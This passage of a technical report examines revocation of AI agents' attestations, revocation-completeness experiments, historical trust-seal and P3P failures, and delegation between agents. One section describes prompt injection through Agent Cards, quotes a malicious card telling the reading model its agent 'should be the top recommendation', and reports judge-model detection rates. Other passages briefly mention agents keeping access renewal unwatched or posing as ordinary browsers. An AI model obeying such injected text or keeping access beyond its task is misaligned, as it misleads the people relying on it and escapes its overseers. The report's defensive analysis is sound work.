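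Pushed lists and OCSP do little for programs other than browsers. *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure* (Alden, 2025) reports that Windows and macOS each have a shared system for downloading revocations, but Linux has none. OpenSSL and similar libraries can check a CRL or an OCSP response, but many programs never use this feature. Curl uses OCSP only if the user turns it on.

Ellie Kanning, a Linux user worried about this gap, asked three projects, including OpenSSL, to consider a system-wide revocation list. Each replied that this was outside its scope. It is hard for individual programs to fill the gap, because each would have to decide which CAs' lists to fetch and keep them up to date.

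Andrew Hutchings, who works on the encryption library WolfSSL, told Alden that shortening certificate lifetimes was currently the only real alternative. Kanning replied that many large companies won't adopt the shortest-lived certificates and that a month is a long time if a key leaks just after the certificate is issued. A Linux program that never checks for revocation is safer with a 47-day certificate than with a 398-day one, but it will still accept a stolen certificate until it expires.

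## Can an agent's attestation be revoked in time?

An issuer can announce a revocation within seconds, and several designs are meant to distribute the notice in five minutes or less, but noticing that something is wrong can take far longer. Revocation also can't undo an order the agent has already placed, and it doesn't stop the agent itself.

### Five stages of delay

Suppose the purchasing agent pays without asking whenever a supplier marks an invoice "overdue". Five things must happen before revoking its attestation protects a seller.

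| Stage | In the example | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone finds an unapproved payment | Sellers can't see who approved a payment |
| Deciding | The issuer confirms the fault and decides to revoke | The company disputes the report |
| Publishing | The issuer updates its list or status service | Staff have to act, perhaps at a weekend |
| Reaching | Every seller's software receives the update | Saved copies, lost messages, sellers the issuer doesn't know |
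| Stopping | Sellers refuse new orders and deal with those under way | The agent has already sent a payment or an email |

The designs for agents mostly address publishing and reaching. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, the documentation of an identity registry for agents, gives a typical method. The registry signs a list of revoked agents. Each receiving organisation has a proxy, a program that screens incoming requests, and the proxy downloads a new copy of the list every 300 seconds by default. If an agent makes one call a second and the registry revokes it just after a download:

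further calls ≤ 1 per second × 300 seconds = 300

If the revocation comes at a random moment between downloads, the average delay is 150 seconds. But with *n* proxies refreshing on unrelated schedules, the last one receives the revocation after an average of 300 × *n*/(*n* + 1) seconds, which is about 273 seconds for ten proxies. An agent that places an order every ten minutes could place at most one in that time, but that order could be for a €4 million machine.

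If nobody noticed the fault for a month, the same one-call-a-second agent would have made about 2.6 million calls before the registry acted. A month is a plausible delay, since eMudhra's predictable keys went unreported for about 18 months. Faster lists therefore help most when the owner spots the problem at once, such as when someone steals a key.

### What the published methods leave open

Sharif's certificate profile recommends that relying parties ask the CA for a certificate's status on every interaction, not just at the start of a session. The CA should update its answers within 60 seconds of a revocation. A relying party must reject the agent if any check fails. For an unanswered query, this is the hard-fail rule that browser makers avoided because of CA outages. The profile also recommends stapling but sets no maximum age for the stapled answer, so an agent could keep presenting an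 old "good" answer until it expired.

In Hood's design, a platform that revokes a certificate broadcasts a notice to every system that has a session open with the agent. Each system must close the session before it handles another request, and the target is to do so within 30 seconds of revocation. A system with no open session gets no notice and must rely on an ordinary revocation list or status check. The draft doesn't require recipients to confirm the notice, so the platform may not learn which systems missed it.

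Hood's instructions also conflict on which sessions systems should close when a certificate is revoked. One passage covers all of the agent's sessions, while another mentions only those that use the revoked certificate. An agent may hold two certificates during a renewal, so closing every session would also cut off those that use the valid certificate. This could happen often, because the platform must revoke the old certificate whenever an agent's permitted actions change.

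A saved revocation list like Clawdentity's works while the registry is offline, but only until the list goes out of date. Once it does, the proxy either accepts every agent that isn't on the old list or rejects all agents, depending on which setting the operator chose. Under the first setting, an attacker who can block the download of a new list can get the proxy to keep accepting a revoked agent.

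Other proposals concern tokens, which are passes that an agent presents to use a service. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver checks a token entirely offline. They think an online check is usually worth the extra delay, and they describe three ways to avoid depending on one central service:

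- Tokens last about five minutes, and the agent has to keep renewing them. To revoke one, the issuer refuses the next renewal.
- Each token refers to the one it came from, and the service checks the whole chain. This takes longer as the chain grows.
- The issuer publishes a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents all valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails once the issuer has removed the token and published a new value.

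*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) is a draft that lets a security tool or an outside identity provider ask the server that issues tokens to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. It addresses cases where a security team does not know which tokens a compromised user has.

| Method | Published figure | Calls still possible at one a second | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status check, Sharif | 60 seconds for the CA to update | 60 | Depends on the CA answering and on fresh answers |
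| Session notice, Hood | 30 seconds, as a target | 30 | Misses sellers with no open session |
| Saved list, Clawdentity | 300 seconds by default | 300 | May accept revoked agents if the list is out of date |
| Five-minute token, Subramanian and Sengupta | 300 seconds | 300 | The agent can't work if renewal fails |

These figures are defaults, targets and recommendations, and nobody obtained them by measuring a working system of many companies.

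### When is a revocation complete?

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested whether a revocation that appears to have succeeded really stops an agent. They studied gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools and decide which calls to let through. A gateway saves a record of what each agent may do, so it needs to hear when that changes. The paper divides the process into six steps:

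| Step | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and saved it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to block the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | None of the forbidden actions took effect during a set period |

Revocation counts as complete only if, for every gateway *g* on a list fixed in advance:

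complete = C0 and C4(*g*) and C5(*g*)

The middle steps show progress but can't settle the question. After saving a notice, a receiver might pass it to all its gateways, or one connection might fail and leave a gateway still accepting the agent. Anyone who sees only C0 to C3 has the same evidence in both cases and must give the same verdict, which will be wrong in one of them.

Liu and colleagues built this second case on 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent signed revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then replayed 225 calls that would create files or database entries. In the fault condition, a firewall rule cut one receiver off from its gateways and left every other connection working. The researchers checked the files and the database directly, so they didn't have to rely on the gateways' reports.

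The researchers ran 30 rounds. With normal delivery, the gateways blocked all 6,750 calls. With the fault, 3,360 calls got through, and all of them took effect. The isolated receiver still acknowledged and saved the revocation in every round, so a dashboard that stopped at C3 would have shown success. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways blocked every call again. A second run on newly set-up servers produced identical numbers.

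The failure rate of 49.78% follows from the experiment's design, because the isolated gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls. It doesn't measure how often such faults happen in practice. The experiment shows how bad the result can be when a fault occurs, and that the usual signs of success don't reveal it.

Another test used a live agent instead of replayed calls. An unmodified agent from the MCPMark benchmark, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, worked on ten tasks twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its authority after its first tool call.

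| Condition | Runs with later calls | Later calls | Calls allowed | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal revocation | 17 of 20 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Notice saved but not passed on | 18 of 20 | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The blocked agents made about two more attempts each and then stopped, while the others continued for about 19 calls. The model is old and weak by late-2026 standards, and only 4 of the 60 runs completed their task properly. A stronger agent might do more with leftover permission, or look for another way to proceed after a refusal.

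Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of spreading revocations among 1,000 gateways while an operator withheld the news from some of them. When the operator withheld it from 20% of gateways, only two met all the researchers' limits on missed revocations, lost service, record-keeping and cost. One sends notices directly and lets gateways fill gaps from their peers and a shared log. In the other, each gateway reads a signed log at intervals.

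| Approach, with 20% of gateways affected | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Direct notices plus repair | 0.9 | 8 |
| Reading a log at intervals | 50.5 | 6 |

With half the gateways affected, direct notices with repair still let through fewer than two calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1. Checking status on every request, as Sharif recommends, took 600 messages per gateway. If gateways refused calls whenever the check failed, legitimate users lost 20% of their service. These results come from models of each approach, not tests of real products, but they suggest why operators may resist the strictest rule.

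The definition of completeness suits a company that controls its own gateways better than it suits a public attestation. A company can list the gateways that accept its purchasing agent and collect a receipt from each. The issuer of an autonomy certificate may not know which sellers have read it, so it can't list them in advance. Liu and colleagues say their verdict doesn't cover unknown gateways or later calls. Their tests also used only one cloud region, one kind of fault, and connecting software they had written themselves.

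### Sub-agents, copies and orders under way

When an agent loses its authority, the sub-agents it delegated to can keep working. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a travel agent called Atlas gives other agents permission to reserve flights and hotels. The traveller can revoke Atlas's token as an "emergency stop". An airline that follows the chain of delegation from the flight agent back to Atlas will find the revocation and refuse the booking, but one that checks only the flight agent's own token may accept it.

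Sharif recommends the same check for certificates, but his profile makes it hard to carry out. An agent can't use its certificate to sign other certificates, so a sub-agent's certificate names the CA as its issuer, not the parent agent. The profile refers to a link to the parent in the block of agent data, but the format it defines for that block has no field for that link. The alternative is a record kept by the platform, which a seller at another company may not be able to read.

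When an agent has copies, the problem determines whether the issuer should revoke one attestation or all of them. Hood lets one agent hold several certificates with different keys and the same identifier. If a thief steals one key, the platform needs to revoke only that certificate. But if the agent pays "overdue" invoices because of a flaw in its model or prompt, every copy has the flaw, including copies at other companies. Revoking one certificate would then leave the other copies with valid attestations for the same faulty design.

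A revocation also arrives too late to recall some work. The purchasing agent may have already scheduled a bank payment for Friday or accepted a supplier's terms by email. Hood's rule stops the next request in a session, but not the one the seller is already processing. Even after an agent loses all its permissions, its agreements remain binding, at least until people at the two companies resolve the matter.

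If an agent is revoked after a seller has accepted its order but before the order ships, the seller has to decide whether to honor it. Clawdentity's list records when the registry revoked the agent, not when the problem began. If someone stole the agent's key a week earlier, that week's orders may be fraudulent even though the agent's status was good when they came in. If the company retired the agent, the same orders are probably genuine. The list has an optional field for the reason, which could help a seller tell these cases apart, but only if the owner fills it in.

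Revocation does not protect a relying party that never checks for it. Many programs other than browsers do not check whether a web certificate has been revoked, and a seller's agent built on the same software could accept a revoked attestation until it expires.

### Revoking an attestation does not stop the agent

Revoking an attestation tells others to stop relying on a statement. It doesn't take away the agent's passwords or switch it off.

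| Action | Immediate effect | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the attestation | Sellers that check stop relying on the payment rule | The agent can still log in, order and pay |
| Remove its credentials | The bank and other services refuse new logins | Open sessions and tokens issued earlier |
| Stop the agent | The platform halts the program | Copies, sub-agents and orders already sent |

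Sharif's profile separates the first and last of these. When someone sends a signed request to the kill switch's address, the profile requires the platform to stop the agent at once and keep a record, but only advises it to tell the CA. A seller could therefore see a "good" status for an agent that its platform has already stopped. That is harmless unless a thief is running a copy elsewhere with the same key, in which case the seller would have no warning.

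Removing credentials can also fail unnoticed. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which two organisations lacked mature procedures for revoking stolen tokens. In one case, the testers had used a stolen token to create a new credential for an application. The organisation's response focused on the user's account and left that credential in place. Wes recommends measuring the time from the revocation command to the last point at which a system refuses access, much as Liu and colleagues require evidence from the gateways.

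In September 2026 NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting tokens, written with CISA. According to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026), the guidance covers lifetimes, revocation and the reuse of stolen tokens, and it includes tokens that automated services use. In one attack it cites, foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from a US agency. To end such an attack, services have to stop accepting the key, because whoever holds it can replace any forged tokens that are revoked.

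The draft of this guidance, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), set a standard lifetime for tokens and allowed adjustments depending on whether an organisation could revoke them and detect theft. By that reasoning, an attestation that nobody can revoke should expire quickly. The draft also suggested a way to revoke specific tokens, as Łaskawiec (2026) pointed out to Keycloak's developers in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*. Following the draft was voluntary unless a policy or contract required it. The consultancy KPMG noted that further guidance for AI agents was still to come.

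In early 2026 NIST also asked for information on the security of AI agents. Identity specialists at the OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit standards body, replied with *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Their main complaint was that people lend agents their own passwords and tokens. If a purchasing agent logs in as the head of purchasing, the company can't shut out the agent without shutting out that person too. The group wants each agent to have its own identity, with a kill switch that doesn't affect its user or other agents.

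Members of the OpenID Foundation group had seen companies store four-month tokens for agents to use. At one call a second, an agent could make about ten million calls with such a token if nobody revoked it. The group recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, and that services also use revocation lists or live status checks so that they can end access sooner after a violation. It also warns that an agent may keep the means to renew its access after finishing its task, when nobody is watching it.

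### Who may revoke?

The party that discovers a problem with an agent often can't revoke it. In Clawdentity's system, a seller can use its own proxy to block a purchasing agent immediately, but only the agent's owner or a registry administrator can revoke the agent everywhere. The documentation advises the seller to block first and leave the wider revocation to the other side. Restricting revocation this way stops a seller from shutting down a customer's agent across the market, but other sellers stay exposed until the owner or administrator acts.

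An owner is well placed to report a stolen key and has every reason to do so, but it has less reason to give up an attestation that wrongly makes its agent look careful. The issuer can withdraw its own finding if someone tells it about the fault, but it must then admit that its tests missed something. A developer may be the first to learn of a flaw that affects all its customers, but a developer with the power to revoke their attestations could also use it to push them into buying a newer version. A regulator could act when the owner and the issuer would both prefer silence, but none of the agent designs described here gives a regulator that role.

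Hood requires the platform to revoke a certificate when the agent's owner asks or when someone detects "a trust violation", which the draft does not define. A rival could report an invented violation to disable a company's agent during a busy week. Hood advises CAs to have a process for disputed revocations but sets no standard of proof and no deadline for a decision, so the company could run out of parts before it wins its dispute.

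The kill switch in Sharif's profile carries a greater risk of abuse. The person invoking it must sign the request, but the profile doesn't specify who may do so. A stopped agent can't restart under the same certificate, so even after a mistaken request it must wait for a new certificate. The platform must also treat the agent as revoked if the kill switch's address is unreachable. An attacker could therefore stop the purchasing agent by overloading that address, without stealing a key or persuading anyone that the agent did something wrong.

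A reversible measure would do less damage when a report turns out to be false. Hood's registry can suspend an agent and later reinstate it, which would let a platform respond to a plausible report before it has finished investigating. But the draft doesn't list suspension among the events that require the platform to revoke the certificate, so a seller that checked only the certificate could keep accepting orders from a suspended agent.

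## What do other agents do with an attestation they receive?

An agent that receives a genuine, unrevoked attestation may skip the signature check, give credit for the document's mere presence, or take it to mean more than it does. The last two mistakes have already happened on a large scale on the web. AI agents add another risk, because text in the document can steer the model that reads it.

### Privacy codes that browsers rewarded

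The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002, was an early attempt to have software act on machine-readable promises. A website could describe its handling of personal data in a full policy. It could also send a compact policy with a cookie, a small file that a site stores in a visitor's browser. The compact policy summarised the part of the full policy about cookies in a line of short codes. For example, TEL means that the site uses the data for telemarketing, and IND means that it may keep the data indefinitely.

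Versions 6 to 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. By default, the browser rejected cookies from a third party, such as an advertiser on someone else's page, if they came without codes or if the codes indicated that they collected personally identifiable information without giving the user a choice. Sites therefore had a good reason to send codes, but the browser couldn't check whether the codes were true.

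In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to check them for undefined codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other.

| Finding | Websites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 11,176 | 34% |
| Required codes missing | 6,402 | 19% |
| Codes that don't exist | 3,839 | 12% |
| No full policy behind the compact one | 26,123 | 79% |
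| Codes acceptable to Internet Explorer by default | 32,758 | 99% |

The sample wasn't random because it came mostly from a search engine's cache, and a few large hosting companies accounted for many of the errors. The error rate by domain was 24%, which is still a minimum because the software couldn't compare the codes with what the sites actually did.

Some errors were typos, but others were harder to excuse. Amazon's entire policy was the made-up code AMZN, and in 2009 Facebook's had been HONK. Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise and checked only for combinations it was set to reject, so it would have accepted both policies, along with 98% of all the faulty ones.

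Thousands of sites had copied their codes from the same few places. A Microsoft support page suggested the line "CAO PSA OUR" to fix a problem with framed pages, even though it lacked required codes, and 2,756 sites in the sample used it. Another 4,360 used a line from a blog run by the publisher O'Reilly, promoted there as a way to get a cookie past any privacy setting. That line contained no formal errors. Leon and colleagues looked for the privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They found no policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes.

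A stricter format check would have caught the Microsoft line but not the O'Reilly one. Leon and colleagues expected such a check to lead companies to correct their visible errors, but thought harder-to-detect errors might then increase.

By January 2002, someone had already proposed this trick, using a policy that would pass Internet Explorer's filter but include an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a W3C mailing list that unknown codes don't change a policy's meaning, so the site would still be making a statement about its practices. Even under that interpretation, the browser would have accepted the cookie.

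In practice, the filter separated sites that sent codes from sites that didn't. A seller's agent would be applying the same test if it admitted any buyer whose Agent Card included "a person approves each payment", and buyers could pass by copying that sentence.

### Which websites obtained trust seals

An autonomy certificate is harder to copy than a P3P code because a third party has to sign it. Web trust seals also involved a third party. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, let websites it approved display a badge about their privacy practices.

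*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether websites with a seal were more trustworthy than those without one. It covered about half a million popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

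| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Seeing a seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

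For TRUSTe, the left side is 874 ÷ 516,183, or 0.17%, and the right side is 50 ÷ 13,198, or 0.38%. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the badge. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

Economists call this adverse selection. Dishonest sites had a lot to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. An attestation issuer's first customers may likewise be better behaved than its later ones.

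BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its members did better, but with only three untrustworthy sites, the difference could be due to chance. The extra checks also made it slow. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated honest companies as untrustworthy. The first point has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send. After a tester gave a single address to one approved site, Maxmoolah.com, it generated 485 emails a week. TRUSTe said the site had since left the programme. But visitors wanted to know whether a site would treat them decently, and TRUSTe's marketing quoted a customer who said the seal had "built confidence".

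Sites benefited from making privacy claims through P3P or TRUSTe's seal, and they risked little by making false ones because hardly anyone compared the claims with what the sites did. If a low autonomy level gets agents into more shops, developers whose agents don't qualify for it will want it too. An issuer that tests thoroughly could turn them away, but it might then face the same delays as BBBOnLine.

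### What people read into a certificate

The padlock in a browser's address bar means the connection is encrypted and the site's certificate is valid for that domain name. A fraudulent shop can have an encrypted connection and a valid certificate, and in 2019 the FBI warned people not to trust a website just because it showed a lock icon or "https".

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, studied how people use website identity information, focusing on extended validation certificates. At the time, browsers displayed the name and country of the company that held one. In one survey, 1,242 people in the US and UK saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC and rated how comfortable they would feel signing in. Some saw the wrong country, such as Russia or Brazil, beside the company's name, but this made no significant difference to their ratings. In each group, no more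 than 8% of those who explained their rating mentioned the country. Many mentioned the padlock or "https", including 21% to 35% of the British participants who gave reasons, depending on the version they saw.

A field experiment gave a similar result. Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users for two weeks in January 2019, and Thompson and colleagues compared them with another 1% who could see it. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser.

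| Behaviour on sites with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Suggested card details accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Clicks to open the site-information panel, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was significant, and some of those clicks were probably accidents, because the company name made the button larger. The experiment simulated a website copy that was perfect except for the missing company name. A missing name might matter more on a site that already looked suspicious.

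The CA/Browser Forum's guidelines state that extended validation doesn't verify that a certificate's holder is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe. Even so, university research discussed in Sectigo's *Root Causes 32* (2019), a podcast from a company that sells certificates, found that sites with extended validation were much less likely to be involved in phishing or malware. People may therefore have ignored a fairly good sign of honesty and relied on TRUSTe's seal, which was a poor one.

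A program will check any field its programmer tells it to, but the programmer has to decide what the field implies and could easily treat "tested at level 4" as "safe to deal with". Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish three properties that such a rule would conflate: what an agent may change and with whose approval, how long its goals and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the world. An autonomy level covers only part of the first. They point out that a short request can affect a live bank, while an agent in a vast generated landscape may be working in a simulator that someone can reset.

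### Do agents check the signature?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many agents verify the documents they receive. The largest survey of Agent Cards, *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, but didn't report how many were signed.

Each developer decides whether an agent verifies the attestations it receives. Developers have to connect the verification functions in A2A's software kits themselves, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Once a developer turns on verification in AG2, it covers every agent card the client loads, including cards from a registry or a saved file. A card passes if at least one of its signatures is valid, so a server can sign with both an old and a new key while switching between them.

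An unsigned card fails under that rule. The A2A specification's weaker advice is to verify only the signatures that are present. A client that does no more than this can't tell a card that was never signed from one whose signature someone removed. OCSP stapling had the same gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls A2A's assurance "a baseline rather than a guarantee", because agents can choose not to sign.

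Many agents don't use A2A. Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of the 30 agents in their index supported it, all on platforms for businesses. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI. Six of the agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections.

An agent may do better by not identifying itself, because a website can show different content to visitors it recognises as agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) calls vendors' voluntary declarations "a liability for everyone else" until agents can prove what they are. An attestation could provide part of that proof, but a purchasing agent has little reason to show one if it expects higher prices or a refusal in response.

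### Text that steers the reading model

When a client agent looks for another agent to do a job, it typically puts the name, description and skills from each candidate's card into its language model's context, the text that the model works from. The model may then follow instructions in a card written by a stranger, because the card's text appears alongside the model's own instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model is only supposed to read.

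Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten ways to manipulate a card. Some influence which agent the client chooses, some misrepresent what the agent can do, and some hide the manipulation from automated checks. Two people independently labelled the 310 published cards and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card included the instruction that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The labels describe only the cards' text, so a harmful agent could still have a benign card.

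A signature doesn't solve this problem, because the card's owner can sign a manipulative sentence as easily as an honest one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues instead had a separate language model with no access to tools judge each card before the client used it. They tested nine models on the real cards and on 600 versions they had altered to include an attack. The table shows five of the nine models.

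| Judge | Suspicious or malicious real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards wrongly flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 5.0% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 25.9% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82% | 0.7% | 69% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96% | 14.9% | 34% |

The last column uses a stricter standard, counting a malicious card as caught only if the judge called it malicious, not merely suspicious. GPT-5.5 gave the best overall results, but 14 of the 39 real cards it flagged were harmless. Newer models may do better. The tests measured whether a judge could recognise bad text, not how often that text would have misled a working agent.

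An attestation with free-text fields would carry the same risk. If the issuer signs a description that the applicant wrote, the applicant could put a hostile sentence into a document that the seller's agent has reason to trust. It is safer for ordinary code to read fixed fields, such as a level or a spending limit, and keep everything else away from the model. But most of the published formats would require a buyer to state its payment rule in free text, which the seller's model should trust least.

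### Passing work to a less restricted agent

Suppose the purchasing agent always stops for a person's approval before it pays. It sends an invoice to the company's finance agent, which operates at level 5 and pays without asking anyone. Both agents have accurate attestations, yet no person approved the payment. The seller's agent has seen only the purchasing agent's attestation, so it expects that a person approved the payment.

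This can happen even when both agents work correctly. A tester who examined only the purchasing agent would find no unapproved payments, because the finance agent made them. The certificate would state a maximum level for one agent, but the seller needs to know about every step between its invoice and the bank.

Zhu and Cai conclude that the agent protocols A2A and MCP make it easier to connect systems but "do not establish trustworthy delegation". *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that A2A does not cover the legal relationship between the two organisations whose agents it connects.

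The remedy depends on who controls the second agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the finance agent belongs to the buyer, the buyer can forbid the handover or make the finance agent ask for approval too. If it belongs to an outside payment company, the buyer depends on a contract. In an open environment, the seller may not know that a second agent took part.

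### Checking permission at the bank

One response is to rely less on the attestation and check permission where the action takes effect. For example, the bank can require an approval code for each payment. It then matters much less whether the seller's agent interpreted the attestation correctly.

This works best when the agent sends the bank a structured request. Zhu and Cai note that a service can then identify the caller, check the details and record the request, which is harder when an agent works through screens made for people. The bank may mistake an agent for an employee if the agent uses the employee's login and resembles an ordinary Chrome browser.

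The check also misses the handover to the finance agent if the bank looks only at who is asking. The finance agent has permission to pay, so the bank accepts its request without learning that the task came from an agent with a stricter limit. Zhu and Cai call for more research on capability-based permissions, in which an agent presents a pass for a specific action instead of relying on its general authority. The purchasing agent could then give the finance agent a pass for one invoice, valid only with a person's approval. But the bank would have to refuse payments without such a pass, or the finance agent could still use its own authority.

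Some of the seller's risks also arise outside the bank. The seller's agent may reserve stock or share a confidential price list because it trusts the attestation, and no check by the bank can undo that.

### Letting authority only shrink

A second safeguard applies whenever one agent passes work to another. The agent that receives the work should get no more authority than the agent that sent it:

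authority of the receiving agent ⊆ authority of the sending agent

Under Zhou's certificates, the permissions an agent gives another agent must be a subset (⊆) of its own. For example, an agent that could pay up to €5,000 could let another agent pay up to €1,000 but not €10,000.

The purchasing agent's payment rule requires it to ask for a person's approval, and a list of permissions can easily leave that requirement out. If the agent may pay €5,000 with approval and passes on permission to pay €1,000, the agent that receives it may be able to pay the smaller amount without asking anyone. A safe handover has to keep every condition as well as reduce the permissions.

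The rule also applies only when the second agent acts on authority it received from the first. An agent that treats an incoming invoice as a new task may pay it under permissions its own owner granted. There is then no chain that the seller or the bank could use to trace the payment to the purchasing agent. Even with a chain, two companies may use different scales, so the receiving agent's software may be unable to determine whether its own level is lower.

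### Refusing by default

The third option is to reject an agent unless it presents a valid attestation that the receiving agent can interpret. This would close the loophole for missing signatures and prevent a program from accepting a certificate while ignoring the limits in it. Thompson and colleagues' review of earlier research also supports active warnings, such as a full page that interrupts the user, over badges that people have to notice. Their evidence concerns people, but a seller's agent could apply the same idea by stopping to ask its owner about an unknown buyer.

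Refusal only helps if the required evidence is hard to fake. Internet Explorer refused third-party cookies without P3P codes, which gave sites a reason to make up codes. A seller that demands an attestation but accepts any issuer's signature could similarly give buyers a reason to choose whichever issuer checks the least.

Refusing every agent that lacks an attestation also shuts out honest newcomers. Few agents could present an autonomy attestation today, and 282 of the 310 Agent Cards in the survey by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked harmless, signed or not. A seller with this policy would lose most of these customers to a less careful competitor. It could instead let unknown agents browse and place small prepaid orders, and ask for stronger evidence before offering credit. That would limit the loss from a false claim, but the seller would still have to decide which issuers to trust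 when a large order arrives.

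## Who can make issuers and agents keep to the rules?

Browser makers decide for shoppers which certificate authorities (CAs) to trust, and can drop a CA that breaks the rules. Nobody has that power over the issuers of agent attestations. Payment networks and large shopping platforms come closest, because they can refuse an agent at the moment of sale.

### How the web disciplines certificate authorities

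The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements have applied to website certificates since 2012. They specify how a CA must check that an applicant controls a domain, what a certificate may contain and how the CA must protect its keys. They also require a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if someone has stolen the certificate's key, and within five days for most lesser faults. The Forum writes these rules but can't punish a CA for breaking them.

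An outside auditor examines each CA every year, but the CA chooses and pays the auditor. DigiNotar had passed its audits before the 2011 break-in. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign, a Chinese CA with many undisclosed faults.

Public incident reports are often more revealing. A certificate authority (CA) that breaks a rule has to explain the cause on Mozilla's public bug tracker and give a timeline and dates for the repairs. Anyone can ask questions there, and the CA's answers are evidence of how well it understands its own systems.

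Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla enforce the rules through their root programs, which require CAs to comply to stay in each company's trust store. Most web browsing happens in Chrome, so a website can hardly use a CA that Google has removed, even if the other three keep it.

### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. By Google's count, Symantec's brands, which included GeoTrust and Thawte, had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in early 2015.

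Its decline began that year with the test certificates for google.com. Symantec's first audit found 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found more in the public logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

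In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors the logs, found another batch of suspicious certificates. It led to CrossCert, a South Korean company that checked applicants on Symantec's behalf. In March, Google's engineers wrote that Symantec had let at least four outside companies cause certificates to be issued and had not supervised them properly. They said the number of doubtful certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000.

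Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading", saying it had wrongly issued only 127 certificates and that no consumer had been harmed. Those 127 had known faults, while Google's count of 30,000 covered certificates from partners whose checks Symantec could no longer vouch for. A browser maker has reason to care about the larger number because it can't tell which of those certificates are sound.

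Google and Symantec spent months negotiating before they settled on a phased withdrawal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Symantec agrees to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA, for $950 million and about 30% of DigiCert's shares |
| December 2017 | DigiCert's systems take over the issuing of new certificates |
| April 2018 | Chrome starts rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when the logging rule took effect |
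| October 2018 | Chrome starts rejecting all certificates from Symantec's old systems |
| December 2018 | Firefox follows, two months later than planned |
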